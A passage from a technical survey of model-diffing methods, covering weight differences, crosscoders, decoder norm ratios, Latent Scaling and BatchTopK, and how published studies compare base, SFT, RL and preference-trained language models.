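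According to Zhong and Raghunathan, Ilharco and colleagues showed in 2023 that scaling the weight difference can amplify or suppress abilities a model acquired in fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues later added the weight difference from instruction tuning to another model of the same architecture, and that model took on much of the instruction-tuned behaviour.

Wei and colleagues tested ExPO on RLVR. This method enlarges the weight difference from an early part of a run. Applied to the first 15% or 20% of training, it recovered 79% to 87% of the full run's gain on MATH across the three models. Those figures include the gain from the early steps before enlargement. Wu and colleagues merged RL models and found that combining differences from separate runs is less reliable.

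### Toxicity after preference training

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an early study of preference training, showed how a small weight difference can change behaviour while leaving the original directions in place. The researchers used DPO to make GPT2-medium less toxic. The model was small and old even then, but they could examine it in detail.

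They treated each MLP block as a sum of contributions from its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,o_i$$

The input vector $k_i$ determines how active neuron $i$ is, and the neuron adds its output vector $o_i$ to the residual stream. To find neurons that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's last-layer activations. They selected the 128 output vectors most similar to the classifier's direction. Many of these vectors raised the probability of insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

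The DPO training set had 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and training converged after about 6,000 of them. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Yet the weights barely changed. Every parameter vector, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training.

Lee and colleagues did find that the toxic neurons were less active after DPO when they ran 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They concluded that small changes across many layers had shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activate these neurons. On this account, DPO bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it, which would explain why the researchers could easily restore the old behaviour.

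*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) disputes how much of the fall in toxicity comes from lower activations in toxic neurons. It selected 256 toxic neurons in each of several models, then ran each original model with those neurons' activations set to their values after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. It should have reproduced most of the fall if lower activations in these neurons were the main cause.

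The result shows that Lee and colleagues identified a real change but overestimated its importance, and that most of the effect must come from elsewhere in the network. It is consistent with the finding that the toxic vectors survive DPO.

### Which inputs use the change

The singular value decomposition gives the input direction $v$ and the output direction $u$ of each piece of the weight change, but not which text produces activations along $v$, or how often. A direction with a large singular value can matter little if inputs rarely align with it, and one with a smaller value can control a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. To find out which inputs a weight change affects, researchers have to compare the two models' activations on text. The toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues studied had almost the same weights in both checkpoints, so they had to run prompts to discover that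 the neurons were less active. Zhong and Raghunathan could label their directions only for behaviour that occurred in the conversations they ran.

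## Training a crosscoder on both models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can make both checkpoints' activations easier to read, but two SAEs trained separately would learn different dictionaries, so a researcher would have to work out which latents correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary for both models.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note they describe as preliminary. They first used it to follow concepts across the layers of one model, then to compare two models.

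### One strength, two decoders

Most studies so far compare a base model with its chat version, so the steps below use the terms "base model" and "chat model". For reward training, the base model would be the starting checkpoint and the chat model would be the reward-trained model.

1. Run both models on the same text. For each token, record the residual stream vector at the same layer of each model, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$.
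2. Feed both vectors to one encoder, which gives each latent $i$ a single strength, $z_i=\max(0,\;e_i^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_i^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_i)$. The vectors $e_i$ and the number $b_i$ are learned.
3. Reconstruct each activation with that model's own decoder. The base reconstruction $\hat h^{\text{base}}$ is the sum of $z_i\,d_i^{\text{base}}$ over all latents plus a constant vector, and the chat reconstruction uses $d_i^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way.
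4. Adjust the encoder and both decoders to minimise

$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

Because the two models share each latent's strength, a latent stands for the same concept in both if it fires on the same tokens, even if its two directions differ. In the earlier SAE example, refusal rose from about 2 to about 3 on one token after reward training. If we ignore the penalty, a crosscoder could describe that token with one latent of strength 1, whose decoder vectors are (1.2, 1.6) before training and (1.8, 2.4) after it. The change now appears in the lengths of these vectors, which are 2 and 3.

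The decoder lengths therefore have to be free to vary. The SAE described earlier kept them fixed so that training couldn't lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors. The crosscoder prevents this by multiplying each strength by the decoder lengths in the penalty.

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's base and chat decoder vectors. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would instead use the length of the joined decoder vector, $\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. If a latent's chat vector has length 2, giving it a base vector of length 0.1 raises the joined length by only 0.0025, but raises the sum by 0.1. The sum therefore penalizes short vectors more heavily and pushes them to zero. Lindsey and colleagues recommend the sum for finding latents specific to one model, but say the joined version may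 be preferable for other purposes.

### The decoder norm ratio

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base decoder vector should shrink to almost nothing. The decoder norm ratio measures this:

$$\Delta_i=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A latent's relative norm difference is 1 if its base decoder vector is zero, 0 if its chat decoder vector is zero, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues label a latent "chat-only" at 0.9 or above, "base-only" at 0.1 or below, and "shared" between 0.4 and 0.6. At the 0.9 threshold, a "chat-only" latent still has a base vector a fifth as long as its chat vector.

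*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* and *Delta-Crosscoder* use a different formula, which divides the length of one model's vector by the sum of both lengths. The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. For a chat vector of length 2 and a base vector of length 0.4, the first formula gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.83. Under the second formula, a latent meets a cut-off of 0.9 only if its base vector is at most a ninth as long as its chat vector. A count of exclusive latents means little unless the paper gives both the formula and the cut-off.

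### First results

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' norm ratios fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. A few thousand had directions that were barely aligned or even opposed, and the researchers suspect that the chat model uses those concepts in new ways. They could explain some of the exclusive latents, but most were not immediately interpretable.

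Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on open models in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on activations from the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using 400 million tokens, half from the Pile (a large collection of mostly web text, books and papers) and half from LMSYS conversations. On average, 81 latents fired per token and the crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in the activations. The same three groups appeared, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model.

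In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model whenever they compare Anthropic's models, rather than that imbalance. They couldn't reproduce this symmetry with synthetic data, where the counts followed the true proportions, and they suspect it comes from their models or training set-up. The number of exclusive latents is therefore an uncertain guide to how much a model gained or lost.

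They also found that exclusive latents fire about ten times as frequently as shared ones, often on unrelated text. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs the penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both, so it brings twice the net benefit. An exclusive latent has to cover more text to be equally useful, and may combine several concepts as a result. The synthetic data support this explanation. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when there were 1,024 latents for 700 true concepts, but not when there were 4,096 latents for 450.

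### How the penalty creates false exclusives

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the crosscoder can label a latent chat-only when the base model has the same concept.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a useful base decoder vector to zero. Suppose a concept lies along the same direction in both models, with a true strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Let the latent's strength $z$ and the penalty $\lambda$ both be 1. A model with true strength $t$ and decoder length $a$ adds $(t-a)^2+a$ to the loss, which is lowest at $a=t-0.5$. The chat vector therefore ends up with length 1.5. For the base vector, the formula gives −0.1, but a length can't be negative, so the best value is zero.

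The norm ratio is then 1, as if the concept were absent from the base model, although it is present there at a fifth of its strength in the chat model. The true strengths would have given 0.9, just enough for the chat-only label. The error is larger for weaker concepts. True strengths of 0.8 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model become lengths of 0.3 and 0, so the norm ratio is again 1 instead of 0.75.

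Latent decoupling can produce the same label without any shrinkage. The crosscoder splits one shared latent into two, one with only a chat vector and the other with only a base vector. A shared latent of strength 1 with two decoder vectors of length 1.5 incurs a penalty of 3. Two exclusive latents of strength 1, each with one vector of length 1.5, give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, so the loss is no lower for the shared latent.

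The split is especially likely to mislead when a concept appears on overlapping but different sets of tokens in the two models. Three latents would describe this clearly, one for tokens where both models have the concept and one for each model alone. But two latents, one per model, can achieve the same loss, and the chat-only latent then also fires on tokens where both models have the concept.

Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in a crosscoder trained with the penalty. In each pair, the chat vector of a chat-only latent and the base vector of a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different text. These pairs may reflect a real difference, in which both models represent a concept the same way but use it in different contexts. Pairs whose latents often fire together are better evidence of decoupling.

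### Latent Scaling

Latent Scaling checks a chat-only latent directly against the base model's activations. It takes the latent's strengths and its chat decoder vector, and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits them to those activations:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_t\left\|\beta\,z_i(t)\,d_i^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(t)\right\|^2=\frac{\sum_t z_i(t)\;d_i^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(t)}{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2\sum_t z_i(t)^2}$$

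Here $t$ runs over tokens. The same calculation on the chat activations gives $\beta_i^{\text{chat}}$, and the two are compared by their ratio, $\nu_i=\beta_i^{\text{base}}/\beta_i^{\text{chat}}$. A value near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both models. Minder and colleagues use a ratio because directions overlap, so $\beta_i^{\text{base}}$ can be above zero even for a concept that the base model lacks.

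In the first shrinkage example, $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27, and $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 2/1.5, or about 1.33. Their ratio is 0.2, which recovers the true relation between the strengths even though the base decoder vector is zero. For the weaker concept, the ratio is 0.5.

A ratio of 0.5 is ambiguous. If a latent is either on or off, $\beta$ equals the concept's strength multiplied by the share of the latent's firing tokens on which the concept is present. The base model could therefore have the concept at half strength on all of those tokens, or at full strength on half of them.

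Two further versions identify which error occurred:

- The error ratio, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, replaces each activation with the part that the other latents fail to reconstruct. A high value points to complete shrinkage, because the concept is in the base activation but missing from its reconstruction.
- The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^{r}$, replaces each activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. A high value points to latent decoupling, because other latents already supply the concept to the base model.

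In the first shrinkage example, the error ratio is 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is 0. In the decoupling example, the reconstruction ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

Latent Scaling searches the base model only along the chat model's direction. If the base model represents the same concept along a different direction, the ratio will be low and the latent will wrongly pass. This could matter in practice, because in one of Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, only 61% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their directions in the two models.

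### Replacing the penalty with a budget

Minder and colleagues' remedy comes from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024). BatchTopK training limits how many latents can fire instead of penalising their strengths. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ largest values across all tokens and latents and sets the rest to zero. In the crosscoder, each value is the latent's strength multiplied by the sum of its decoder lengths. Tokens use $k$ latents on average, but the number can vary widely. Bussmann and colleagues saw some tokens use a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's latents no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

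BatchTopK reduces complete shrinkage because nothing in the loss penalises a decoder's length. In the worked examples, the base vector keeps its length of 0.4, and the weaker concept gets the correct norm ratio of 0.75. BatchTopK also reduces decoupling, because replacing a shared latent with a split pair uses two places in the budget on each token instead of one.

The budget also favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, will displace an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed both tests did not increase. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* and *Delta-Crosscoder* treat the bias as a more serious problem and set aside part of the dictionary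 for differences between the models.

### The two crosscoders compared

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of each kind on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and about 100 firing per token. They call the version with the penalty the L1 crosscoder, because L1 is the mathematical name for a sum of absolute values. They classified 3,176 of its latents as chat-only and 1,437 as base-only, compared with 134 and 5 for the BatchTopK crosscoder.

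Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents were false discoveries, since 2,132 of them (67%) had a reconstruction ratio above 0.6. Only one of BatchTopK's 134 chat-only latents did. BatchTopK also found more latents that were specific to the chat model according to Latent Scaling. It had 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, while the L1 crosscoder had 13. Below 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201. A norm ratio of 0.9 is therefore a strict cut-off for a BatchTopK crosscoder, and 134 is not an estimate of how many concepts chat training changed.

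In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the norm ratio correlated at 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. Chat-specific latents have a high norm ratio but low reconstruction and error ratios, so these correlations are presumably negative and reported without the minus sign. Minder and colleagues conclude that the norm ratio is a valid measure of chat-specificity for this type of crosscoder.

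However, much of the agreement with the error ratio follows from the definitions. If training has minimised the squared error, the error ratio equals the length of the base vector divided by the length of the chat vector, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. A norm ratio above 0.9 then guarantees an error ratio below 0.2. The reconstruction ratio is a more independent check, and so is a separate experiment in which Minder and colleagues inserted groups of latents into the base model's activations.

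They also tested whether the latents were interpretable by having Llama 3.3 70B explain each latent from examples of text that activated it. They scored each explanation by how well it distinguished new activating examples from texts with similar meanings that didn't activate the latent. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by the two errors scored significantly lower than the others. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about the same whatever the scaling ratios.

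These errors may partly explain why so many of Anthropic's exclusive latents were hard to interpret. In the L1 crosscoder, latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83). Some of the frequent, mixed latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed to competition could therefore be shared concepts whose decoder vector in one model had shrunk to zero.

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents respond to specific features of a request. One has an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?". Another fires on a question about the current price of gold, which the model can't know, but not on a question about what determines the price. Several relate to refusal. One of these responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another fires on a hostile remark about French people but doesn't fire when a user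 asks how to build a bomb.

### Latents on template tokens

About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. These tokens account for 97% of activations for the latent that fires after the model has refused a request, but only 16% for one that detects false statements by the user.

The chat model may use these tokens to collect information about a request before it starts to answer. Minder and colleagues cite studies that found this, including for refusal. But some of the latents could reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the template. The crosscoder can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because in both cases the chat model has an activation pattern that the base model lacks.

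Training a crosscoder without the chat template may reveal fewer chat-only latents. Kissane and colleagues labelled speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" because the official template often broke the base model. By Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, 265 of the resulting crosscoder's 16,384 latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder trained with the template. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary could both have contributed to the difference. The errors caused by the penalty also appeared without the template, and shrinkage seemed even more common.

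### Results for other models and for reinforcement learning

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs. In the table, "exclusive" latents have a norm ratio of at least 0.9, and "false" ones also have a scaling ratio above 0.6. The last column counts latents with both scaling ratios below 0.4, whatever their norm ratio.

| Before and after | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false | BatchTopK: both ratios below 0.4 |
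|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% | 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% | 1,263 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% | 517 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 (medical training) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron (reinforcement learning) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – | 2 |

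The last row matters most for reward training because it isolates a reinforcement learning stage. Nvidia made the Nemotron model by giving DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model unusually long reinforcement learning. In the L1 crosscoder, 59 latents appear to be new after this training, but 58 of them fail the scaling test. The BatchTopK crosscoder has no exclusive latents, and only 22 qualify even with a looser limit of 0.6 on both ratios.

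This fits the reuse hypothesis and the finding by Meng and colleagues that RLVR leaves most next-token predictions almost unchanged. It is weaker evidence that the training created no new concepts, because BatchTopK favours shared latents, and a latent for a change confined to a few tokens does little to reduce the average error. The crosscoder also learned from chatbot conversations and a public set of reasoning traces, neither of which consists of Nemotron's own answers. A new latent would be more likely to appear if the crosscoder were trained on text where the two models diverge.

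### A new latent or an old one in a new place

Minder and colleagues say that the method cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an existing one that now activates on different text. This is because both models share a single activation strength for each concept.

A latent can pass every test for being specific to the chat model even when the base model already had the same direction. Suppose the base model uses a refusal direction in legal disclaimers, and training makes the model use it for harmful requests too. On those requests, only the chat model's activations contain the direction, so the crosscoder can reconstruct them with a latent that has no base vector. The norm ratio is then 1. Latent Scaling gives about 0 because it only weights tokens on which the latent fires, and the base model doesn't use the direction on those tokens.

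The label "chat-specific" therefore means that the chat model has this direction on these tokens and the base model does not. A further check is to search the base decoder for a vector close to the latent's chat vector. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a latent that was shared or leaned toward the base model. This rules out close copies within the dictionary, but the base model could still have a direction that the dictionary missed, or one that training rotated slightly.

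### Settings to report

The crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B show how much the settings can vary between studies of the same two models.

| Setting | Kissane and colleagues | Minder and colleagues, L1 | Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 73,728 | 73,728 |
| Average number firing per token | 81 | about 100 | 100 |
| Chat format | "User" and "Assistant" | Gemma template | Gemma template |
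| Initial length of decoder vectors | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Variance explained, base and chat | 77.9%, 77.6% | 83.6%, 84.9% | 88.1%, 87.0% |
| Latents with a norm ratio of 0.9 or more | 265 | 3,176 | 134 |

A paper should report all of these, along with the source and number of training tokens, the learning rate, the penalty $\lambda$ or the budget $k$, and the share of latents that went permanently silent. The initial decoder length is easy to overlook, but Minder and colleagues found it crucial for successful training. For Llama 3.1 8B, they had to reduce it to 0.3 and lower $k$ gradually from 1,000 to 200, which also kept latents from going silent.

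Papers can describe the same layer differently, so the layer needs an exact description. Minder and colleagues count from zero, so their layer 13 is the output of the fourteenth block. Kissane and colleagues call the same point the input to layer 14. They left out the token that marks the start of a text because its activations are usually abnormally large and might destabilise training.

Researchers should say whether they rescaled the activations. Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, which raises the norm ratios. If the chat activations were 10% larger throughout, a fully shared latent would have a norm ratio of about 0.55 instead of 0.5.

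Finally, the paper should give the norm ratio's formula and cut-offs, the scaling ratios of every latent it calls exclusive, and the share of each latent's activations that fall on template tokens. Minder and colleagues computed their scaling ratios on 50 million tokens, which took about six hours on one H100 processor. Training each crosscoder took about ten hours on an older A100, so for a model of this size it is practical to train a second one with a different random seed and see which exclusive latents reappear.

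## Isolating latents specific to the reward-trained model

A crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version can't separate the effects of reward training from those of SFT. In the Nemotron comparison, which isolated a reinforcement learning stage, nearly all the latents that looked new failed the scaling test. Other researchers have approached the problem by training RL and SFT models from the same checkpoint, or by redesigning the crosscoder to give each model its own latents.

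### SFT and RL from the same base model

Reinforcement learning on mathematics often improves a model's other abilities, while SFT on mathematics often damages them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the reason in the models' activations. They trained an RL model and an SFT model from each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, all for one pass over the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The RL models used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers and no KL penalty. The SFT models imitated worked solutions that reached the correct answer, written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

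The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH500) and on three multiple-choice tests of other knowledge.

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science) | HeadQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% | 31.7% |
| with SFT | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% | 31.2% |
| with RL | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% | 33.7% |
| with SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% | 31.2% |
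| with RL | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% | 36.1% |

The RL models beat the SFT models on every test here, but their gains over the base models are uneven. The largest gain outside mathematics is 30 points on CommonsenseQA, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1%, about what guessing among the five options would give. Much of this gain probably came from handling the test format better, since mathematics problems can hardly have taught the model that much common sense. The same model gained only one point on HeadQA.

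The SFT and RL models that Shi and colleagues compare were trained on the same problems, but the SFT models learned from another model's solutions and the RL models from their own. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times higher ($5\times10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$). Both differences tend to make the SFT update larger, regardless of the reward's effect. Shi and colleagues nevertheless describe the training data as identical and attribute any difference between the models to the training method. An SFT model trained on the base model's own correct answers, like the control arm described earlier, would have been a closer match.

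### A crosscoder for three models

Shi and colleagues first trained a separate crosscoder for each trained model and its base model. They used middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens of text, half of it reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and half general text. Because latents in separately trained crosscoders don't correspond to each other, this method can't show whether SFT and RL produced the same new latent.

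They therefore trained a crosscoder on all three models at once. Each latent has one strength and three decoder vectors, $d^{\text{base}}$, $d^{\text{SFT}}$ and $d^{\text{RL}}$. The Model Attribution Score (MAS) is each model's share of the total decoder size. For the RL model, it is

$$\text{MAS}_{\text{RL}}=\frac{\|d^{\text{RL}}\|_1}{\|d^{\text{base}}\|_1+\|d^{\text{SFT}}\|_1+\|d^{\text{RL}}\|_1}$$

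where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The three scores for a latent add up to 1. A latent that is equally strong in all three models scores one-third for each, and one found only in the RL model scores 1 for RL. If both kinds of training create the same latent, it scores one-half for SFT and one-half for RL, so a search for scores near 1 would miss it.

The two models in each pairwise crosscoder shared most latents. SFT produced many latents nearly exclusive to the trained model and some nearly exclusive to the base model, while RL produced few of either. The three-model crosscoder showed the same contrast. Shi and colleagues present these results as distributions without counts. They also found the contrast in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although that model had already gone through post-training.

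The score depends only on the size of the decoder vectors, so it misses latents whose direction has changed but whose size has not. Such latents may be informative. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents with poorly aligned directions often respond to specific contexts, frequently to a single token.

### How the penalty distorts the score

Shi and colleagues trained their crosscoders with the penalty on decoder lengths that causes shrinkage and latent decoupling. They report using neither BatchTopK nor Latent Scaling, so their attribution scores are not corrected for these errors.

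This effect could be large. In the earlier shrinkage example, the penalty shortened every decoder vector by 0.5, or to zero if it was shorter than that. Suppose a concept has the same direction in all three models, with a strength of 0.4 in the base model, 0.6 in the RL model and 2 in the SFT model. The correct SFT score is 0.67. The penalty reduces the decoder lengths to 0, 0.1 and 1.5, which raises the SFT score to 0.94 and makes the concept look almost exclusive to the SFT model, although all three models have it.

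The distortion is much smaller when training only adjusts a strong concept. With strengths of 2 in the base and SFT models and 2.4 in the RL model, the correct RL score is 0.375 and the measured score is 0.388. If SFT changes activations more than RL does, the penalty will therefore exaggerate the difference between them. SFT probably did change these models' activations more, which agrees with the earlier measurements of weights and output probabilities. The claim that SFT adds many new latents and discards old ones needs a scaling test. Many apparently exclusive latents failed that test in Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, which were trained with this penalty.

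The choice of text may also favour SFT. The DeepSeek-R1 traces are long worked solutions by a reasoning model, much like the text the SFT models learned to imitate. Shi and colleagues did not include answers from their RL models, the text on which an RL-specific latent would be most likely to fire.

Shi and colleagues also trained crosscoders on five checkpoints from each run and compared the 50 latents most specific to the trained model at each one. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early in training, whereas the RL lists had almost no overlap between neighbouring checkpoints until near the end, which they interpret as continued exploration. But these were again separate crosscoders, and they do not explain how they matched the latents. Small errors in the norm ratios would be a simpler explanation for the turnover. If RL creates hardly any exclusive latents, the top 50 will have similar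 ratios, and such errors will reorder the list even if the model's representations are stable.

### Latents chosen on problems where RL helps

The attribution score describes the latents but doesn't connect them to behaviour. Shi and colleagues used a different procedure to find the latents behind the RL models' better performance outside mathematics.

1. For each of five multiple-choice tests, select the questions that the RL model answers correctly and the base model gets wrong.
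2. Record both models' activations at the last token of each question, and encode them separately with each model's part of the crosscoder's encoder.
3. For each latent, average the RL strength minus the base strength over these questions.
4. Keep the latents whose average is above 20% of the highest average for that test.
5. Keep only the latents that pass on all five tests.

This left 50 latents for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. The selection used neither the attribution score nor the norm ratio, so these latents are not necessarily specific to the RL model.

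Encoding the models separately in step 2 is a weakness because the crosscoder learned to add their contributions before applying its threshold. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models, but the encoder detects it mainly from the RL model's activation. If that activation contributes 2.5, the base model's contributes 0.5, and the encoder's constant is −2, the joint strength is 1. Encoded separately, the strengths are 0.5 for the RL model and 0 for the base model, so the latent wrongly appears stronger in the RL model.

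Agreement across the tests could also come from their shared format. All five use multiple-choice questions, and all the activations come from the last token. A latent that helps a model answer in this format would pass every test, whatever the subject.

Shi and colleagues then set the selected latents to zero in the RL models and, separately, fixed them at a high value of 3.0 in the base models. They evaluated both changes on the questions from step 1 and on similar questions from two other tests, LogiQA and PIQA, which they had not used to select latents. The table gives the results in percentage points. The guessing rates come from the number of options in each test.

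| Test | Guessing rate | RL loss, Qwen3-4B | RL loss, Qwen2.5-7B | Base gain, Qwen3-4B | Base gain, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 46.2 | 21.9 | 36.3 | 12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 43.9 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 24.4 |
| HeadQA | 20–25% | 21.2 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 14.3 |
| SciQ | 25% | 14.0 | 44.4 | 38.0 | 55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 33.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| LogiQA | 25% | 24.5 | 24.0 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
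| PIQA | 50% | 17.6 | 11.8 | 28.2 | 32.9 |

They conclude that these latents control generalisation and that the base model already has the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it. The choice of questions may exaggerate the effects. The RL model initially gets all of these questions right and the base model gets them all wrong, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's accuracy or raise the base model's. Even if fixing 50 latents at a high value only scrambled the base model's choices, its accuracy would rise to the guessing rate.

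By that standard, only seven of the 14 gains in the base models are clearly above what scrambling would produce. The gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are the most convincing. On LogiQA and PIQA, the tests meant to show that the effect transfers, every gain is at or below the guessing rate. On every test, more than half of the RL models' answers stayed correct after Shi and colleagues removed the latents.

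Changing an equal number of randomly chosen latents with similar strengths would show how much of each effect comes from simply disturbing the model. The experiment also needs results on complete tests, because strengthening the selected latents might fix some answers and break others. On HeadQA, RL raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only one point, so it must have broken nearly as many answers as it fixed.

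### Preference optimisation with a corrected crosscoder

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used BatchTopK and Latent Scaling to study SimPO, a preference optimisation method, applied to Gemma 2 9B after instruction tuning. Their crosscoder had 114,688 latents, of which an average of 100 fired per token.

Boughorbel and colleagues isolated the effect of reward training by comparing the instruction-tuned model directly with the SimPO model. No latent had a norm ratio below 0.1 or above 0.9, which matches the result for Nemotron. They suggest that SimPO adjusts a narrow range of behaviour without adding new representations.

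They then compared each model with the pretrained base model, using a separate crosscoder for each pair. They found 113 latents exclusive to the instruction-tuned model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO model. A language model sorted these latents into categories, and the researchers compared each category's share between the two models. They report that SimPO increased safety mechanisms by 32.8% and linguistic capabilities by 43.8%.

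These percentages come from very small changes in the number of latents. The published shares fit totals of 112 categorised latents for the instruction-tuned model and 89 for the SimPO model. Safety would then account for 18 latents in the first and 19 in the second, and linguistic capabilities for seven and eight. Even if we treat the latents as independent samples, the change in the safety share is only about one standard error. The reported 68.5% fall in the share for hallucination management corresponds to a three-quarters drop in the count, such as from four latents to one. Training the same crosscoder again with another random seed could easily change the counts by this much. Latents found in the SimPO model but not the base model could also have come from the instruction tuning that the SimPO model inherited.

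The direct comparison is therefore the more informative one, but its negative result is not conclusive because of BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents.

### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduces a design that sets aside space for differences, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC). Its purpose was to compare models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Before training starts, the researcher divides the dictionary into three sets: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for shared latents. Leaving out the constant vectors, the reconstructions are

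$$\hat h^{A}=\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}z_i\,d_i^{A},\qquad \hat h^{B}=\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}z_i\,d_i^{B}$$

The latents in $I_A$ take input only from model A, and their decoder vectors for model B are exactly zero. Masking their gradients maintains both constraints during training. An error in reconstructing model B can therefore change the shared latents and those in $I_B$, but not those in $I_A$. In an ordinary crosscoder, both models' errors affect every latent, so a latent that begins to capture a difference between the models can drift towards a shared concept that reduces both errors.

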